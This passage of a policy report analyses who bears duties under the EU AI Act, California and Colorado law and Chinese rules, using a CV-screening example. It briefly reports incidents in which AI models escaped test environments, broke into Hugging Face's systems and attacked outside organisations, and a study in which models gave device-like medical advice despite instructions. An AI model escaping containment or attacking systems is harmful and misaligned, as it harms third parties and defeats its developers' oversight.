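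These decisions do not settle the matter for model weights. Programmers can read source code, but nobody learns much by reading a model's billions of numbers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A government could defend a licensing rule for weights on the same ground. Researchers would reply that publishing weights is how they share their findings and let others check them. The objection is strongest against a general licence for all open models and weaker against a narrow rule based on a demonstrated danger.

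SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid the licensing problem, since developers need no permission to publish. But they require developers to make statements, and the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Requirements to report test results and incidents should be easier to defend, because that information is more factual.

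### The first months of enforcement

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

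The European Commission has also opened a channel for downstream providers to report infringements by the companies whose models they use, and another for whistleblowers. The CV-screening firm could complain if its supplier's documentation was missing or useless, although it might hesitate to report a supplier it can't replace.

Staffing may limit what officials can do with such reports. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put the new team at 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that considered the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

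The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that officials now assume a provider has checked whether its model is general-purpose or has systemic risk, prepared its documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

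Two incidents during the summer gave the AI Office a harder case. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk's summary of reporting by Rapporteur, the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

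On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. But a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far, officials have not accused either company of breaking the law.

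The most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, which the open letter to EU leaders identifies as a weakness that an investigation might expose. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. At present, underreporting would come to light mainly through a leak, a whistleblower or an incident too public to hide.

### Models that stay inside the company

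According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, which Andrš quotes, a model reserved for internal research played the largest confirmed part. A provider's duties, however, depend on placing a model on the market. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of doing so: through an API, a software library, a public repository, a cloud service, a chatbot, a mobile app, or a copy on a customer's own servers. A company that has done none of these things can argue that it has no duties yet.

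Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and that researchers commonly expect a company's best models to be the ones it hasn't released. A developer may use such a model to write code, check security or train its successor. A law that ignored the time before release would miss the period when the people using the model knew least about it.

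The Commission already treats some internal use of a model as placing it on the market. *Are you a GPAI model provider?*, a guide by the law firm Weil, gives two examples. The Act covers a financial company whose staff use its own model to prepare investment recommendations, because the recommendations affect clients even though clients never use the model. A company whose model only helps employees draft internal reports is outside the Act.

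The second company might lose that protection if its model were powerful enough. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. This reading would cover most of the models that worry people, but it comes from an explanatory document based on the Act's preamble, and a court could disagree.

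Pistillo argues more fully from the text that the Act covers a model a company uses internally as part of an AI system. Article 2 applies the Act to providers who place a system on the market or "put it into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. But engineers seldom use a bare model. They connect it to an interface, files and tools, which makes it part of an AI system. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market.

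He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to a modest in-house tool but exempt the company's most capable models. Still, the argument has two weak points. First, its decisive step relies on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. Second, if a company's staff use the model only in San Francisco, it is hard to describe this as the company's "own use in the Union". The Act also covers systems whose output people use in the EU, but a research model may produce nothing that reaches Europe until something goes wrong.

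Companies can also rely on two exemptions for research. The first, in Article 2(6), covers systems or models that a company developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because "sole" excludes a model with several uses and the preamble distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research, as does the EU's regulation on chemicals. On that reading, a model that helps build the next commercial product does not qualify. A company could respond by citing the preamble to the EU's data protection regulation, where scientific research has a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. It could also argue that, because the exemption covers systems *or* models, a system made purely for research might qualify even if the model inside it had other uses.

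The second exemption, in Article 2(8), looks more useful to OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, and Apollo Research takes this to include experiments, pre-training and the later training that improves a base model. Both summer incidents happened during tests, so lawyers doubted in October that the Act applied to them at all. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

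Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition fits a planned trial in a hospital much better than an agent escaping onto the internet. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which expressly requires providers to assess risks from a model's *development*. That word would have very little effect if the Act never applied to anything done before release.

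The guidelines count everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so much may depend on whether the research model came from the same run as a product already on sale. If OpenAI's research model shared a run with a model it was already selling in Europe, the Commission could argue that the research model was on the market and that OpenAI's duties as its provider had begun. If OpenAI had pre-trained it separately and never sold it, the companies' argument would be much stronger. This is an inference from the guidelines, which do not discuss the case and do not bind the courts. If it is right, a company could avoid the rule by keeping its riskiest experiments on a separately trained model, though it would have to pay for another very expensive training run.

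California's SB 53 deals with the problem by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of those assessments. This removes most of the argument about what counts as a market, though a developer might still dispute whether testing a model counts as using it.

### Free licences and closed markets

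The Act exempts providers of open-source models from part of Article 53. They need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for downstream firms, and providers outside the EU need not appoint a representative. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, and must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. A research-only licence would therefore not qualify, even if anyone could download the weights. The European Commission adds that the provider must not charge for the model.

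Openness can only partly replace the paperwork this exemption waives, because weights show what a model computes but reveal little about its training data. If the CV-screening firm switched to an exempt model, it could run its own tests without asking anyone, but it would lose its right to an explanation from the developer. The risk is limited because models with systemic risk get no exemption, however open they are. Below that level, the exemption gives developers a reason to choose an open licence and to keep their training compute under the threshold.

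A developer can also try to avoid the Act by refusing to serve Europe. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's approach, a developer may not count as the provider if it clearly excludes distribution in the EU, including inside other companies' products for the EU market. If a downstream firm nevertheless builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the firm becomes the model's provider instead.

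That rule ensures that somebody is responsible, but the responsible company may be unable to do the job. Suppose the CV-screening firm ignored such a clause and sold its tool in Germany. It would have to give regulators a description of a training process it had never seen, and the developer would have no duty under the Act to help. The firm's only realistic options would be to change models or leave the EU market. A developer that sells access through an API has little reason to exclude the EU, because it would have to give up European customers. A developer that publishes weights for free loses much less, since it can write the exclusion into the licence and leave the file online.

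The wording of the exclusion also matters. Meta's 2024 terms for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images withheld the licence from companies based in the EU, but allowed people there to use finished products containing the models. An American firm could have built one of these models into a CV tool and sold the tool to a German employer. Terms that leave such a route into the EU market probably don't exclude it clearly enough to relieve the developer of its duties.

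## What is asked of those who build and use applications, and why start with them?

The AI Act makes the software firm that sells the CV-screening tool and the employer that uses it responsible for checking whether the tool ranks applicants fairly. Their duties follow from the tool's purpose, so they would be much the same if the firm replaced the general-purpose model with a small one it trained itself.

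### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Article 16 lists the duties of a company that provides a high-risk system. The system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling it, the provider must assess it against these requirements, sign a declaration that it complies, attach the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and register it in an EU database. The provider must also run a quality management system, and must correct, withdraw or recall any high-risk system that it later finds does not comply.

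For a hiring tool, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for certain biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed one. The CV-screening firm could therefore test its tool, judge the results adequate and start selling without anyone else reviewing them, although a national authority could ask for the file later.

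Article 26 sets the duties of deployers, which are lighter. The table applies the main duties of both articles to the example.

| Who | Duty | In the CV-screening example |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Identify and reduce risks | Test whether the tool marks down career gaps, and change the scoring instructions if it does |
| Software firm | Give deployers clear instructions | State which kinds of job, languages and CV formats it tested |
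| Software firm | Design for human oversight | Let recruiters see the reasons for a score and overrule it |
| Employer | Follow the instructions and assign oversight | Give a trained recruiter the authority to reject the ranking |
| Employer | Use relevant and representative input data, where it controls the data | Remove outdated job descriptions from the database |
| Employer | Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | Suspend the tool and alert the firm if it seems to present a risk |
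| Employer | Inform the people affected | Tell applicants that the tool helps to choose between them |

Under Article 86, an applicant can also ask the employer to explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Most private employers do not have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it, because the Act requires this mainly of public bodies, companies that provide public services, lenders and insurers. The maximum fine for breaching Article 16 or 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

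The software firm may find the data requirements the hardest to apply. Systems developed without training a model need to meet them only for their test data. The firm could claim this lighter rule because it trained no model, but an official could object that its product contains a model somebody else trained. Either way, the firm cannot inspect the developer's training data, so it can offer little beyond careful testing.

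These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring. It set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Some products will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The CV-screening firm therefore has a reason to launch by November 2027 and then avoid changing the tool, even if it has faults that need fixing. Its supplier might still replace the underlying model. The preamble refers to a "significant change to the design" of the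 system but does not explain whether a supplier's update would count.

Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers systems whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If the CV-screening firm added a chatbot that interviewed applicants, the chatbot would have to identify itself as AI. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect. Those whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to add the marks. A company that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The law firm Cobalt points to Commission guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that help companies comply.

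### Colorado and China

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the original law would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers and required annual impact assessments. The replacement, SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, drops both. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

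Most of the new duties arise when a decision is made. According to Particle's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law*, a deployer must give notice before using the tool, keep records for three years, explain a decision in plain language, and offer correction and meaningful human review. Companies that build the tools must also make disclosures and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* adds that the attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by the day the law takes effect, so companies could have very little time to adapt to the final rules.

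A rejected applicant in Colorado may get more practical help from the state's law than from a European conformity file, because the law lets applicants have wrong information corrected and a person review the decision. But it relies on applicants to notice a problem and complain, and nobody has to look for a pattern across thousands of rejections. An employer could also use the familiar defence that the ranking is only a convenience and does not "materially influence" decisions because the recruiter makes them all, even if the recruiter never reads past the first ten names.

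China attaches duties to services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that use the technology to generate text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A provider is responsible for the content its service generates and must stop any illegal content it discovers. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

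The measures also cover how the model is trained, because a provider must use lawfully obtained training data. A company therefore has duties about training if it offers a public chatbot, but not if it has the same model and no public users. The measures would probably not cover an employer that used the CV tool internally, however badly the tool treated applicants, so they are much better suited to controlling what the public reads than to preventing unfair hiring.

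### Why supporters start with the application

According to Ball (2025), supporters of this approach believe it protects innovation because model developers remain free to experiment. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made an early version of the argument in April 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). He wrote that the creator of a model cannot guarantee harmless use any more than the developer of a web browser or word processor can, and that making creators liable would leave such tools to big businesses with large legal teams. He wanted rules for high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm a16z, compares a model to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no separate regime for how to make one. a16z invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter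 rules on developers.

The comparison to a hammer fits open-weight models better than models the developer hosts. A hammer's maker has no part in how it is used, but a developer that hosts a model processes every request and can refuse some of them.

A stronger argument is that testing a model alone can miss harms that depend on how it is used. Wang and colleagues borrow the term "framing trap" for an evaluation that leaves out the people and organisations around a system. They apply it to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. They argue that such an assessment may misjudge where harm arises because it omits how users behave and what an organisation does with the output. In the hiring example, the harm depends a great deal on whether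 a recruiter reads the low-ranked CVs, which no test of the model can show.

Medicine alone has the same range of uses. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) mentions diagnosis and writing clinical notes among the possible uses of language models. A wrong diagnosis is usually more dangerous than a clumsy note. An article in Fortune (2026) says that testers cannot predict what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet, and proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead of a one-time certificate. Application firms and deployers would have to cooperate, because they see how the system is used.

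Supporters also want to rely on regulators who already know their sectors. Wang and colleagues observe that AI raises problems in copyright, defamation, fraud and biosecurity, and that each field has its own doctrines and experts. Copyright judges have spent decades separating original works from copies, while biosecurity officials control dangerous materials and take precautions before a risk is certain. A single AI regulator would have to learn all of this. The EU moved partly in this direction in July 2026, when it transferred most of the rules for AI in machinery from the AI Act to its machinery law.

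But expertise in a sector does not guarantee good evidence about AI. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by August 2024. Clinical performance studies were missing for 24% of the devices, and only 2% of the investigations were randomised trials. Devices approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. The FDA has regulated medical devices for half a century, and most sectors have no regulator with similar powers to examine products before sale.

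Problems that cross sectors are harder still. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) gives the example of companies that use AI to charge customers different prices for the same product, which can harm customers' privacy and finances. A privacy regulator and a consumer regulator might each act, or each leave it to the other. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare stretching old laws to cover new technology to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which save time but make later work slower and less reliable. They want Congress to rebuild the rules and create an expert agency.

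The way governments collect reports of AI incidents offers evidence for their complaint. Schwab and colleagues found that India, Israel and South Korea mostly route such reports through systems built for cyberattacks, financial crime or data breaches. These systems have experienced staff and established powers. But an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and produces no suspicious payment may not have to be reported to anyone, however much damage it does.

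Finally, supporters argue that rules about use last longer than rules about technology. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* points to HIPAA, the American health privacy law of 1996, which still governs how AI tools handle patients' data although its drafters knew nothing of such tools. HIPAA's rules about data have aged well, but its list of who must follow them is out of date. It covers mainly healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so somebody who describes their symptoms to an ordinary consumer chatbot usually gets no protection from the law.

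Lists of uses go out of date too. The EU added two prohibited practices to the AI Act within two years, after applications that produce fake nude pictures of real people became widespread. The lists can also grow very long. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* highlights another writer's warning that regulating by "use" or "risk" sounds friendlier to the market but often covers far more. Judging by the decisions listed in Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*, Colorado's law could affect any employer that uses software to hire, promote, pay or assess staff, whereas a rule for the most advanced models might apply to a dozen companies.

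### When the provider disclaims the use

Suppose a recruiter without CV-screening software pastes forty CVs into a general assistant and asks for the best five. The assistant may do much the same thing as the specialised tool, but its provider's terms, advertising and instructions all rule out use in hiring. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, that consistency would probably keep the assistant out of the high-risk category, so Article 16 would not apply to its provider. The employer might itself become a provider under Article 25 by changing the system's purpose, but a small employer is unlikely to know this. If the assistant's provider had clearly ruled out such a change, it would not have to help the employer.

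The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as part of risk management. This means use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour may well lead to. The requirement applies only if the system's stated purpose has already made it high-risk.

Medical device law has the same weakness. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose language models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. Providers do not have to meet medical device requirements unless they intend their models to influence clinical decisions.

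Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether instructions could keep a language model within the limits for unregulated software. American law exempts some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, on conditions that include clinicians being able to review the basis for the advice, so that they don't depend mainly on it. The researchers instructed two popular language models to comply with the FDA's guidance on such software, then tried to induce advice that would need authorisation. Despite the instruction and their own disclaimers, the models readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios, although the FDA had authorised no language model for that purpose.

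The models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. The experiment measured what the models could be led to write, not how often doctors or patients ask for such output or come to harm from it. Still, it weakens the assumption that a provider can settle what its product is for just by stating a purpose.

A company that openly claims a medical purpose faces much stricter regulation. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that in 2025 a clinical tool called Prof Valmed became the first product based on a language model to receive European certification as a moderate-risk medical device. It uses an OpenAI model to search a curated database of guidelines and published literature. Its maker had to comply with medical device regulation, while a general assistant that answers the same question from a patient needs only a disclaimer. The law therefore discourages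 companies from being honest about a product's purpose and makes the less controlled version easier to sell.

One reply is to judge providers by what they can foresee as well as what they intend. The EU did this in 2026 when it banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December, providers may not sell a system intended for either purpose. They also may not sell one whose design or training makes such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, unless they have reasonable safeguards. A disclaimer alone is not a defence. Wang and colleagues, who generally oppose rules on technical design, had suggested a similar requirement for filters in image generators because the harm is immediate, easy to cause and hard to undo.

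Legislators would find it harder to extend this test to hiring or medicine. Nobody has a legitimate need to make abuse material, so a filter can refuse every request for it. But comparing CVs is lawful and often helpful, and an assistant may be unable to tell a recruiter from a careers adviser preparing a class. If every foreseeable high-risk use counted, a general assistant would have to meet the requirements for hiring, lending, schooling and policing. A narrower duty might work. A provider that can see many users ranking job applicants in bulk could be required to warn them, limit the function or treat it as a supported use. This would not address open-weight models.

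### Small customers, hidden uses and people who break the law

A small employer can comply with every instruction and still not know whether the CV tool is fair. Suppose it receives 60 applications in a year, ten of them from people with career gaps. The tool shortlists 15 of the other 50 applicants, or 30%, but only one of the ten. If the tool treated both groups alike, a result that low would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. A supplier with a hundred such customers could combine their figures and would find that 100 of the 1,000 applicants with career gaps had been shortlisted, when it expected 300. Chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, but the supplier would still have to check whether the two groups were equally qualified.

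This is a good reason to place the main duty to test on the software firm rather than on each employer, as the Act mostly does. The Act also requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Since July 2026, employers may also use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but the amendment expressly creates no duty to do so.

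The software firm must manage the risks of a model it did not build, a problem that *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* examines under the EU's medical device rules. A manufacturer normally starts with a defined task and works out what could go wrong and how likely that is. But a general-purpose model fine-tuned for one medical task still has many other abilities, and the company must justify claims about the safety of the whole product. Restricting what users can type and what the product can return would make this easier, but the product would lose some of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

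Officials may also not know that a system is being used. Providers must register high-risk systems in listed areas, and a provider that invokes an exemption for a minor task must register too, though the July amendments shortened the form. Public authorities must register as users but private employers need not, so the database can show that a CV tool exists but not which companies use it. The recruiter who puts forty CVs through a general assistant does not appear at all. Requiring every business to register each use would create a lot of paperwork and would probably still miss that recruiter. Applicants' complaints and inspections of employers seem more likely to find such cases.

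Rules for legitimate businesses do little to stop people who intend harm. A fraudster will not label a cloned voice as artificial just because Article 50 requires it. Supporters reply that fraud is already a crime, and a16z adds that complex rules for developers would not change the criminal's liability. This argument is persuasive where the police can find the offender and a court can compensate the victim. It is much less persuasive for a biological attack, because neither arrest nor compensation would repair the damage.

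Wang and colleagues offer a better answer for some of these cases. They would examine the whole "risk chain", the steps from intention to harm, and strengthen the barriers that AI leaves in place. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for dangerous materials, license researchers and enforce laboratory security, whichever model the person consulted. Regulators should then check whether AI is removing the obstacles that existing laws depend on, for example by suggesting ingredients that nobody controls. A cyberattack has fewer physical steps where governments can intervene, so this approach offers less protection against it, and acting on the model itself becomes more important.

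Rules about use also begin too late for some accidents. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the summer's attacks on other organisations happened during research and testing, before the companies released the models involved. Supporters of rules on applications could call the testing a use and punish the resulting break-ins under computer crime law, but a penalty afterwards would not ensure that the developer had built a secure testing environment. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want policymakers to oversee how companies run such experiments.

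### Where governments have put the duties

Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that governments outside the United States and China have mostly attached their rules to applications, and have seldom made the duties binding. They found 136 provisions about evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, in sixteen jurisdictions. Of these, 43 place the duty on a deployer, 40 on a provider and 30 on a national authority. Ninety of the 136 allow or require an organisation to assess itself, and only 30 provide for an independent assessor.

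Six of the 136 are in binding law. Two of the six do not require anyone outside government to test a developer's model. Under one, the European Commission assesses certain systems itself before they go on sale. The other, a Brazilian judicial resolution, requires audits of the impact assessments for AI used in courts. The researchers normally made one record for each section of a law, so a strong article and a vague paragraph in a strategy each count once toward the total.

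The survey contradicts itself on South Korea. Its abstract reports that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but its main text counts two binding provisions that apply to developers, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's framework act. Article 30's wording fits the abstract. It lets the science minister support voluntary testing and certification, and asks businesses only to try to obtain certification before offering "high-impact" AI, a category defined by sensitive uses. Korean developers do have a binding duty to assess risks above a compute threshold, but it comes from Article 32, and the survey treats risk assessment as a separate subject from evaluation.

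Prohibitions lean further towards use. The researchers found 90 that forbid a use of AI, 24 that forbid a capability and 13 that forbid a harmful result. About half of the prohibitions on use are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capability. This is partly because legislators could add bans on use to existing criminal, election or online safety laws, which already regulate what people do.

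Enforcement is weaker. An official can test for a forbidden capability before release, but can usually act on a forbidden use only after somebody has attempted it. More than half of the prohibitions do not specify how anyone would detect a breach. Those that do usually rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and only about one in seven assigns the monitoring to somebody else.

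## When does a downstream firm take on a provider's duties?

A company can become the provider of an AI system or model that somebody else made. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it becomes the provider of another firm's general-purpose model if it changes the model significantly, usually by training it much further. In practice, whether a change is significant depends on how much computation the company uses to make it.

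### Renaming, modifying or repurposing a system

Renaming is the easiest case to recognise. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, assigns the duties in Article 16 to a company that puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market. A contract can allocate those duties differently. An employer that relabelled the CV-screening tool as its own could become responsible for the tool's risk management and conformity assessment.

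Substantial modification is harder to judge. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a change is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs its own assessment, but the firm need not retest unchanged parts. The paper is part of a CERRE series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

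Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department starts using the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes probably qualify if the original assessment did not anticipate them. He is less sure about using the tool for all the retailer's vacancies, retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings. None of these adds a function, but each could change who gets an interview.

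Whether a downstream firm becomes a provider depends partly on what the vendor's first assessment covered. If the vendor described and tested a wide range of possible changes, fewer later changes would count as substantial. A narrow assessment is presumably cheaper to prepare, but it makes customers more likely to become providers. Schnurr also worries that many minor updates could together transform a system even if none was substantial on its own. He suggests that officials consider periodic checks on the cumulative effect, but acknowledges that these would add to firms' compliance costs.

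Even a planned update to one system can make another company's product perform worse. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its assessment allowed, and the estimates improve. But the alarm system now receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it on, and may perform worse. No firm has made a substantial modification, so Article 25 does not make anyone responsible for the combined result.

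Scholars disagree about how easily an employer gives a general assistant a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, write that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its HR department uses ChatGPT to initially screen a few candidates, even if a person checks the result. Schnurr considers a milder case, where recruiters rank the candidates themselves but ask an assistant to summarise CVs or compare qualifications. He finds the law unclear here and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. AI agents complicate this because an agent might start screening candidates as part of a broader task, even though nobody had decided to use it for recruitment.

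Once a new provider takes over, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system but must help its successor. The July amendments specify that this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing what help they will give. It has no exception for suppliers who rule out high-risk uses, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether they still have to help. The paragraph exempts free, open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. On this wording, the CV-screening firm could ask even the publisher of an open model for an agreement, although Article 53 may excuse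 that publisher from preparing information for downstream firms. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission plans guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification.

### A third of the original compute

The Act has no equivalent of Article 25 for general-purpose models. Its preamble recognises that firms may create a new model by modifying an existing one, but does not explain when the modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission decided that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

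For the 70-billion-parameter model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the line is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose a firm trains the model further on a billion tokens, which is about a million CVs at a thousand tokens each. By the formula used earlier, this takes:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is one five-thousandth of the threshold. To cross it, the firm would have to train on about five trillion tokens, a third of the amount used in the original training. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed number would have penalised firms that modify large models.

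If a firm doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The 70-billion model has no systemic risk, so its threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 63 times lower than the one based on its actual compute. The firm would reach it after about 80 billion tokens. The substitute threshold is usually stricter because most models used more compute than the threshold for their category. If a developer keeps its compute secret, its customers may therefore take on duties they might otherwise avoid.

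Customers who modify a closed model through an API may not know how many parameters it has, so they may be unable to calculate even the compute they used themselves. They might not count as the modifier, though, because the developer normally keeps control over the weights, which the guidelines treat as an important factor in deciding who made the change.

A firm that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the obligations for model providers manageable. These obligations are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the guidelines then presume that the modified model has it too. The new provider must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties, which the guidelines do not limit to the change.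 The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect the risk.

Few small firms are likely to reach that threshold, because a third of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.9 million chip-hours at the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier. The threshold is deliberately high so that, according to the European Commission's FAQ, "the vast majority of developers" can build on existing models without excessive burden. A spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". The rule protects small firms mainly because they tend to make small changes, and it equally benefits a large bank that trains a model only lightly.

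The same change can have different consequences under Article 25 than under the guidelines. The table lists the likely results, some of which are inferences from the texts.

| Change | Provider of a high-risk system? | Provider of a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|
| An employer puts its own name on the CV tool | Yes, though a contract may allocate the duties differently | No |
| An employer adds video analysis that the original assessment did not foresee | Probably | No, if the general-purpose model stays the same |
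| An employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the tool's settings | Unclear | No |
| A company uses a general assistant to screen applicants | Yes, according to Hacker and Holweg | No |
| A firm trains the 70-billion model on a billion tokens and sells it for general use | No | Probably not |
| A firm trains the 70-billion model on six trillion tokens and sells it for general use | No | Yes, on the one-third indicator |

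### Small changes with large effects

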